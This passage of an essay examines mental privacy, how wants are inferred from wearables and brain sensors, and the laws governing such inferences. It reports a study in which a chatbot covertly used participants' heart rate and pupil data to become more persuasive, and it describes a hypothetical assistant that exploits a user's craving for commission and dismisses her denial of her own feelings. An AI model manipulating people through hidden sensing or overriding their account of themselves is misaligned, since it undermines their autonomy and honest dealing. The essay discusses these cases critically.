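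Little evidence shows which of these steps people accept. Magee and colleagues report that more than one in five Americans regularly use fitness wearables, which suggests that those users accept being recorded but doesn't show whether they accept inferences about what they want. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 global survey by the chip designer Arm, in which respondents were uncomfortable with AI systems that seemed intrusive, such as emotion-detecting devices. The survey is old, and general discomfort doesn't show whether people would accept a wristband that chooses music but reject one that reports to an insurer. A more useful survey would cover each step separately and specify who receives the result.

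Ruth also can't consent for other people. Her camera films her partner, her children and dinner guests. The company could program it to ignore everyone except Ruth, but the software would have to analyse a visitor's face to check that it isn't hers. The wristband is less intrusive because it records only the person wearing it, but if Ruth's pulse rises whenever a particular neighbour visits, the recording may suggest something about their relationship that the neighbour never agreed to reveal. A visible recording light and an easy off switch would help guests, although a guest may feel awkward asking Ruth to turn the camera off.

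### What is at stake?

One answer is a right to *mental privacy*, which Ienca and Andorno propose. It would protect brain data, including data that people don't consciously control, from illegitimate access. They don't regard the right as absolute, and leave open whether courts could sometimes order a brain scan. Their definition covers recordings from devices that measure the brain, so it would not protect Ruth, whose assistant uses only a camera and a wristband. Magee and colleagues later proposed the broader category of *cognitive biometric data*, meaning neural or other bodily data that someone could use to infer mental states, explicitly including desires. This category fits the moral concern better, since Ruth has the same reason to object whether a company learns of her craving from her pulse or from her brainwaves.

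*Cognitive liberty* is a wider idea, which the legal scholar Nita Farahany describes in *Your right to mental privacy in the age of brain-sensing tech* as a right to mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Other versions include both a right to use technology to change one's own mind and a right to refuse it. On this view, Ruth's freedom to use the assistant matters too, so a complete ban could wrong her. Chandler similarly notes that people sometimes want others to read their brain activity, for example when they can't communicate or are trying to clear their names.

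*Neurorights* are proposed human rights that protect the brain and mind. Ienca and Andorno list four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The NeuroRights Foundation, which grew out of work by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues, promotes five, which *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists as mental privacy, personal identity, free will, freedom from bias and fair access to technology that enhances mental abilities. Ienca and Andorno count something as a threat to mental integrity only if it involves direct, unauthorised manipulation of neural signals that causes harm. Secretly stimulating someone's brain could qualify, but offering Ruth chocolate at the moment she craves it would not.

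Another account concerns control over how we present ourselves. A host who dislikes a present can still smile and thank the guest, and a nervous surgeon can reassure a patient. Chandler calls the ability to shield one's mental states from others a critical social skill. A wristband that revealed the host's disappointment would expose a fairly trivial fact, but it would take away the host's choice to be kind. Wajnerman Paz (2021), in *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?*, asks whether mental privacy is part of personal identity. It could be, if who we are depends partly on our relationships and on what we choose to share in each of them. This account explains why Ruth might tell her sister about a craving but not want her employer to know, even if the employer would do nothing about it.

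### Don't people already read one another's faces?

Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, doubt that brain data needs new rights, because they find existing privacy rights adequate in principle. People constantly infer what others think and feel, and we generally see nothing wrong with it. Brain data reveals little about the mind until someone combines it with other information. Browsing histories can also reveal hidden preferences, and because much online behaviour is habitual, people don't fully control what it discloses. They conclude that treating the brain as special could weaken efforts to protect personal data of every kind.

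They prefer the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that a flow of information should respect the norms of the setting it comes from. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is passed on. If a friend sees Ruth wince at a curry and cooks something else next time, the information has stayed where she would expect. If the assistant infers the same dislike and the company sells it to a health insurer, the recipient and the conditions have changed. We should then ask whether the new flow undermines the purpose of the setting, since a new flow isn't automatically wrong. Ruth uses the assistant to make her evenings easier, and she could hardly relax if her reactions affected her insurance.

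Differences in scale, permanence and power also weaken the comparison with friends. A friend glances at Ruth's face now and then, whereas a headset camera that measures her pupils 120 times a second takes 432,000 readings in an hour. The friend forgets most of what they see, but a company can keep its recordings until it has a better decoder. Ruth can read her friend's face in return, but she can't observe the company's reactions, and the company may control something she needs, such as a job.

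Susser and Cabrera could accept all of this, because the same differences apply to online tracking. Their argument works well against rights that protect only brain data. Ienca and Andorno themselves accept that a new human right should respond to a common and serious threat. At present, cheap cameras and wristbands seem a more common threat than brain scanners to people's control over what others learn about their wants. It makes more sense to protect people against certain inferences and uses, whichever sensor the data came from.

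### Exploiting a want the person hasn't noticed

Accurate inferences can still wrong people. Suppose Ruth is trying to eat less sugar, and the assistant detects a craving before she is aware of it. The company earns a commission on food orders, so the assistant asks whether she would like "something nice" delivered. Ruth orders chocolate without knowing why it asked then. She may have agreed to the recording, the inference and even the suggestions, but the company has used a craving she wants to resist to undermine her goal of eating less sugar. If she had asked the assistant to warn her about cravings, the same inference could have helped her resist.

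This kind of manipulation doesn't require bodily sensors. Susser and Cabrera mention leaked documents suggesting that Facebook could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt "anxious" or "overwhelmed", which might be a profitable time to advertise to them.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden sensing could make a chatbot more persuasive. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an old language model, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. Participants learned only after the second conversation that the chatbot could use these signals.

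Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which people began with a neutral opinion.

The study doesn't establish that the bodily data caused the difference, because turning sensing off also removed the chatbot's instructions to infer and adapt. With those instructions, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions, which may have been enough to make it more persuasive. A better control would keep the instructions but supply another person's readings.

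The results also give some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink. Disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the smaller advantage, and with 24 people the study could have missed a real reduction in the effect on opinions. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." People in that position know about the recording but can't recognise how it influences what they hear.

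### Treating a denial as a mistake

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that she seems annoyed with her partner. She says she isn't, and it replies that her readings show otherwise. Her pulse may well have risen, and she may have felt a flash of irritation. But when she said she wasn't annoyed, she may also have been deciding to let it go. If the assistant records her answer as an error and keeps treating her as annoyed, she loses some of her authority over what her feelings mean for her. If it treats denials as signs of suppression, nothing she says can correct it. Chandler adds that people who defer to readings of their brains may begin to doubt their own perceptions.

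Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that people should have the final say because of the limits of measurement:

1. The meaning of an emotional expression can be defined as the distribution of labels that people would give it under fixed instructions.
2. In some cases, the labels would remain divided however many people gave them, so no single label captures the meaning.
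3. In practice, researchers have too few labels to estimate this division reliably for an individual case.
4. We should not treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover.
5. The person having the emotion has the best access to its context, so the final say belongs to them.

For example, if two of five people label a message "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral", a system that outputs "confused" with high confidence hides the disagreement. This is a good objection to such systems, but it does little to support Ruth's authority. The labels come from onlookers, and their disagreement may show only that the message was unclear to them. Ruth might know exactly what she felt, and a better sensor might detect it. Inoshita also allows a system limited authority when there is almost no disagreement. But Ruth most needs others to take her denial seriously when everyone thinks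 she looks furious and she isn't.

Inoshita is more convincing in arguing that people's authority comes from their responsibility for interpreting their feelings in context, which doesn't require them to be infallible. Ruth can be wrong about whether she has a craving and still be the person who decides what to do about it. A perfect decoder would not remove that authority. Her partner may still reasonably suspect that she is annoyed, since respecting her authority doesn't mean believing everything she says.

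### Which safeguards would help?

*On-device processing* keeps the raw recordings on Ruth's wristband or phone, which makes it harder for a company to reuse them or for a thief to steal them all at once. In the review by Magee and colleagues, only Magic Leap explicitly guaranteed that its headset processed biometric information on the device by default and that the company never collected it. Apple's Vision Pro headset collects eye-tracking data about what people select, but not about everything they look at. This restores some of the filter, because selecting something is usually deliberate. But a wristband could still detect Ruth's craving and prompt her to order chocolate without sending her pulse data anywhere. A company could also keep the recordings private and sell the inferences. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, Ienca and Farahany warn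 that laws protecting only raw neural data don't address this danger.

Showing Ruth the inference would let her see what the company has concluded about her, but it could also sway her view of her own mood, as a leading question can. Wei and colleagues recommend showing when a system has access to bodily data and when it uses that data to adapt its replies, rather than simply displaying an uncertain guess about the person's state. They also propose logging which signals the system received and what instructions it followed, so that an independent investigator could check its behaviour. Finally, they recommend letting people turn off both the signals and the instructions to adapt while keeping the service. That would make refusing easier, provided the company didn't charge more for it.

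Ruth also needs a way to contest an inference. Magee and colleagues observe that the right to correct personal data may be more meaningful for faulty inferences than for raw recordings. Ruth has little reason to correct a pulse of 90, but she can reject the conclusion that she was angry, and she shouldn't have to prove that she was calm. The company could keep a record that the wristband detected arousal, but delete the label "angry" and stop acting on it. This safeguard still puts the work on Ruth, who may never notice most of the inferences.

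R. S. Kim has proposed building respect for the person's account into the system itself. *Who gets to say how you feel* explains that the system adds a penalty for contradicting the user to the usual penalty for prediction errors. *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* reports a simulation that tested whether such penalties could change a system's behaviour, but did not test them with users.

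A simplified version shows how the size of the cost matters. Suppose every mistake costs 1, and contradicting the user costs an extra *c*. If the system assigns a probability *p* to the user being wrong, accepting the denial has an expected cost of *p*, and contradicting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) + *c*. The system will therefore contradict the user when

*p* > (1 + *c*) ÷ 2

If *c* is 0.5, it does so whenever it is more than 75% confident, and if *c* is 1 or more, it never does. An overconfident decoder will pass the 75% threshold too often.

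A firm rule against overriding explicit refusals is better than a small penalty for doing so. If Ruth says she doesn't want chocolate, the assistant shouldn't order it, however strongly her body responds. Even if the assistant correctly infers that she craves it, it doesn't have her permission. The rule should also stop the assistant from asking again every time her pulse rises, since repeated offers could wear her down.

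Some exceptions are reasonable. Chandler notes that drowsy people may not realise they are drowsy. If a car's sensors reliably detect that a driver is falling asleep, it may be right for the car to slow down even if the driver insists on continuing. The justification is the danger to the driver and other people, whether or not the driver secretly wants to stop.

A person may also give conflicting instructions. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant on Monday to refuse any order for chocolate after nine at night, then asks for some on Friday night. A strong craving doesn't show which instruction she endorses, because she already expected cravings when she gave the first one. If she had also told the assistant on Monday to hold her to this for an hour whatever she said later, an hour's delay would respect her plan. Otherwise, the assistant could remind her of Monday's instruction, but it should then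 accept her answer.

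## How does the law treat inferences from bodies and brains?

A law can protect people from having their wants read by regulating where the data came from, what someone infers from it, or what they do with the inference. American states have mostly regulated the source, by giving special protection to *neural data*, roughly information recorded from a person's nervous system. The European Union's AI Act focuses on the inference, and some newer rules restrict particular uses, especially at work. Few of these laws mention preferences, so it is often unclear whether they cover them.

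Suppose an online shop wants to know whether Ruth prefers chocolate to an orange so that it can choose which advertisement to show her. It could infer her preference from the EEG headband she wears to meditate, from the pulse and skin conductance her smartwatch records, or from the way her mouse slows down over the pictures on its website. If the three methods are equally accurate, Ruth has much the same reason to object to each, but the law may treat them very differently.

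### Rules about the source

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to protect neural data as sensitive information under its privacy act, according to *On the Same Wavelength* (Browning, 2025). California followed that year, and Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* names Connecticut and Montana as the next states to act. The states' definitions of neural data differ in ways that matter to Ruth.

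| State | What counts as neural data | EEG | Smartwatch | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if someone uses or intends to use them for identification | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| California | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural information | Yes | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
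| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system | Yes | No | No |
| Montana | Measurements of either system, but not physical effects of nerve activity such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate | Yes | Probably not | No |

Colorado passed the country's first neural privacy law, but it may not treat Ruth's brainwaves as sensitive. The law places neural data within a wider category of "biological data", which covers only data that someone uses or intends to use to identify a person. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, gives the same interpretation. The shop already knows who Ruth is and wants her brainwaves only to learn her tastes.

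The watch is hard to classify under California's definition. The sympathetic nerves that control sweating belong to the peripheral nervous system, so a regulator could say the watch measures nerve activity. The shop could reply that it measures sweat, and that any conclusion about nerves is inferred from non-neural information, which the definition excludes. Ruth's pulse makes a weaker case for nerve activity than her sweat does, because the heart also generates its own rhythm.

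Lawmakers had reason to exclude inferred information: motor nerves control the hand that moves the mouse, so a broad reading of "peripheral" would otherwise turn every click into neural data. But the exclusion also means that two wristbands could support the same conclusion about Ruth and have different legal status, depending on how directly each measures her nerves.

The states also give people different rights over sensitive data. Colorado and Connecticut generally require a company to get consent before processing it, while California lets people tell a business to limit its use. California's right applies only if the business intends to infer characteristics about people. The shop does, so Ruth could limit its use of her EEG recordings.

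A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells EEG headsets, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) calls this the first time a court had found that a consumer neurotechnology company failed to protect someone's brain data. José Muñoz, who wrote the article, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

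Girardi had chosen Emotiv's free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. The company kept them in its cloud even after a user deleted their account, and its privacy policy allowed it to share them for purposes he had not specifically approved. The court sided with Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. His complaint was about retention and reuse, so the court did not need to decide what the company could infer about his mind. Someone could make the same complaint about a smartwatch or a log of mouse movements, but the constitution's words about the brain would help them less.

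### Is it enough to protect neural data?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove says it isn't. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), Solove accepts that neural data needs protection but argues that this can't achieve what lawmakers want:

1. Lawmakers protect neural data because they want to protect the privacy of the mind.
2. Companies can learn a great deal about the mind from data that isn't neural, including data about the body.
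3. A law that protects only neural data therefore leaves much of the mind unprotected.

Solove also objects that many definitions leave out the peripheral nervous system. Adding it would help with some wearable devices but would not answer the main argument, which applies equally to mouse movements and shopping records.

The research on preferences supports the second step. In one experiment, the price of a product and strangers' ratings of it predicted people's choices better than their own brain scans did. Similarly, the neuroscientists Cohen and Halassa (2026) argue in *The brain is overrated, part 2* that everyday wearables can often read the mind better through the body than through the brain. If they are right, a company that wants to know what Ruth likes has little reason to record her brainwaves, so laws about neural data will seldom affect it.

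*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that existing privacy rules are often inadequate for mental privacy, and that legislatures should create a special category for neural information, as they have for genetic information. One reason to do so is that researchers have decoded silent sentences, with many errors, from electrodes in the brain, which nobody can do from a computer mouse. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste add in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices worn on the scalp can be used to infer attention, emotion and sexual orientation. A category based on the source of the data is also fairly easy to apply, since an inspector can see whether a product contains EEG electrodes without knowing what its software is used to infer. Finally, it is easier to set limits before companies have built businesses on the data.

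These are good reasons to protect neural data, and Solove's argument doesn't count against them, but they don't justify leaving the watch and the mouse unregulated. The comparison with genetics even supports regulating them. Defenders of a special category might want to copy the main American law on genetic discrimination, passed in 2008. That law covers a family's medical history, which people can report without any DNA test, as well as genetic test results. It also forbids health insurers and employers to use the information in certain ways.

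### Rules about the inference

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Under the Act, biometric data includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, even if nobody uses them to identify a person. Brainwaves and pulse are physiological characteristics. Mouse movements are behavioural and probably count as biometric data, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines include the way a person types, but a list of the products someone clicked on would not count.

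All three of the shop's methods may therefore use the right kind of data, but it is harder to say whether a preference is an emotion or an intention. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, don't mention preferences. They give excitement, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions, and they exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that only detects drowsiness in drivers isn't emotion recognition.

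The shop's software infers an emotion if it detects that Ruth enjoys looking at the chocolate, and an intention if it detects that she has decided to buy some. But Ruth can prefer the chocolate while feeling no emotion and intending to buy the orange. Researchers have trained decoders directly on people's choices between snacks, so software can rank snacks without estimating any emotion. Read literally, the Act might not apply to such software.

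A regulator could answer that Ruth's preference rests on liking, and that liking is close enough to satisfaction. This seems the better reading when the software uses her momentary reactions to the products, because otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by renaming the output from "enjoyment" to "preference". It is less convincing when the software estimates a lasting taste from months of behaviour. The Act's wording allows both readings.

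Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, which makes it easier for an employer to argue that inferring a preference is lawful. The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, and its guidelines don't accept general monitoring of employees' stress as a medical use. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

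Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. Developers must manage the system's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible, and whoever uses it must tell the people exposed to it. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for these systems until December 2027 at the latest, without changing the definition of emotion recognition or the workplace ban. The Act's current text gives the exact date.

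The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also applies. It gives biometric data extra protection only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely, so Ruth's EEG would not qualify on that ground. But it gives the same protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveals such facts indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could have revealed their sexual orientation.

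If the shop inferred that Ruth was dependent on alcohol, that inference would probably count as health data, whether it came from her brain signals, readings from her wrist or her mouse movements. An inference that she likes chocolate would usually be ordinary personal data, but the shop would still need a legal basis for using it, such as her consent, and would have to tell her what it was being used for.

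California's main privacy act treats an inference as personal information if a business draws it to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including their preferences. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask to see their data are generally entitled to see such inferences, even those the business generated itself. So Ruth could find out what the shop had concluded about her, whichever device it used. But the act doesn't classify that conclusion as sensitive. Colorado's privacy regulations give special treatment only to inferences about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation.

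Rules of this kind fit Ruth's objection better than rules about the source, because they don't depend on the device. But they require lawmakers to decide which inferences matter, and Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that this is becoming nearly impossible. Solove describes how the retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. If a law ignores inferences, companies can learn sensitive facts without collecting sensitive data, but if it covers everything from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, almost all data becomes sensitive.

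Solove argues that inferences also undermine consent. Target's customers knew they were telling the shop that they had bought lotion, but not that they were revealing a pregnancy. Ruth would be in the same position if she agreed to let a website record her mouse movements to "improve navigation". Solove concludes that giving individuals control over their data has long been unworkable and that AI has made it a farce.

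Some of the evidence in the essay is weaker than it sounds. Solove reports that researchers inferred drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy and political party with 85%. In the original study, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), these figures measure how often a model could tell apart two people, one from each group, not how often it was right about everyone. If few people use drugs, most of the people the model identified as drug users might not be. A law is still needed, since an insurer could also charge Ruth more because of a false inference.

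### Rules about the use

California's newest law combines all three approaches. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Under the state's usual timetable, it will take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or to infer anyone's emotional state. Its definition of neural data comes from the state's privacy act.

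Suppose Ruth's employer wants to know which of two screen layouts she prefers, or which one frustrates her.

| What the employer infers | EEG | Smartwatch | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference for one layout | Banned | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Frustration with a layout | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The answer in the top row depends on the source of the inference, so that row has the same gaps as the state's privacy act. The source makes no difference in the bottom row. Unlike the AI Act, the Californian law doesn't require an inference about emotion to come from biometric data, so it could cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of their emails.

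The law has no exception for employees who agree to monitoring. That removes a choice some might want, but it also stops employers from getting round the ban by pressing people to sign a form. The law allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety" but doesn't define safety, so a haulage company could probably use EEG to detect tired drivers, and other employers may try to justify wider monitoring on the same grounds. It also exempts some aviation, space and defence work under federal requirements.

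CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) records how legislators narrowed the bill. Earlier drafts would have stopped employers from inferring religious beliefs or disability, or from drawing conclusions from the way people walk. They would also have let employees sue. The final version gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, which might not deter a large company unless officials count each employee or recording as a separate violation.

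Muñoz argues in *The Transmitter* for going further and governing brain data by its use. The argument starts with scientists, who must collect and share recordings under definitions that vary from state to state. An EEG recording is the same file whether a laboratory uses it to study sleep or an insurer uses it to set a premium. A rule about how the recording is used can stop the insurer without holding up the research, which a rule about its source would also burden. Solove's earlier article *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) similarly argued that privacy law should focus on harm and risk instead of the nature of the data.

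A rule about use would treat Ruth's three cases consistently. A law that prohibited shops from timing advertisements to exploit a craving would apply whether the shop had detected the craving with a headband, a watch or a mouse. Ruth could still use the same inference to help her eat less sugar.

But uses are harder to observe than sensors. Ruth can see her headband but not why an advertisement appeared when it did. A company can also store recordings for years and find a use that no legislator thought to prohibit. Girardi's complaint against Emotiv shows why rules about use also need limits on retention, since a company may already have shared a recording by the time it misuses it.

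Lawmakers also have to decide how harmful a use must be before they prohibit it. The AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that repeatedly sold alcohol to someone trying to stop drinking might meet that standard. One that sold Ruth a bar of chocolate when she was craving sugar probably would not, even though it undermined a goal she endorsed.

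American rules about use also face a constitutional difficulty. Yaeger (2026), in a study of Minnesota's proposed framework, lists constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges for neural privacy law. Freedom of speech is one likely barrier. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors, because the law singled out particular speakers and messages. A ban on using inferred cravings in advertisements might meet the same objection, though the state would have a stronger argument if the advertisements exploited something people couldn't help revealing.

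### What Congress and international bodies propose

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos, November 2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. But the FTC has to apply those tests case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices. If the shop promised not to analyse Ruth's pulse but analysed it anyway, the FTC would have a fairly clear case. The case would be harder if the shop's policy mentioned the analysis in vague terms.

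Three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025) would require the FTC to study how to govern neural data and other related data, but it would not regulate companies directly. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025), a legislative tracker, lists the bill as still in committee. The bill covers more kinds of data than the state laws do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025), the study would include measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems, as well as related data that can reveal cognitive, emotional or psychological states. This related data could include readings from Ruth's watch and perhaps her mouse.

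UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) says the recommendation creates no enforceable prohibitions and is meant to encourage countries to reform their own laws. The recommendation emphasises informed consent but warns that unequal power at work and in commerce can make consent less meaningful. The Stanford article adds that consent may not be enough when a device produces uncertain inferences that people neither understand nor control, which is close to Solove's objection.

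In September 2026, the group that advises the European Commission on ethics argued that concentrating on data misses part of the problem. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* focuses on what it calls infrastructures: the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that together collect signals, interpret them and adapt to the person. Because such a system can shape the preferences it is measuring, the group wants regulation to cover the whole process. It acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed. The following month, a United Nations report warned that brain signals from a gaming headset or wellness gadget could one day be used against the wearer in court (dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026)).

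The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also published a paper in October 2026. It drew on a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the companies generally distinguished physiological data from "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions. OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki said that a single set of rules was unlikely to suit every company and that governance should depend on context, purpose and risk. The paper's recommendations include clearer legal categories for neurodata and clearer responsibilities for the companies that handle it.

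At the same event, Jared Genser, a lawyer for the NeuroRights Foundation, recommended treating both neural data and the inferences from it as sensitive from the start. This would protect the shop's conclusion about Ruth only if it came from her headband rather than her mouse. Genser also said that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, while almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. A regulator that checks whether a headset is medically safe has no particular reason to consider whether a shop should use it to find out what Ruth wants.
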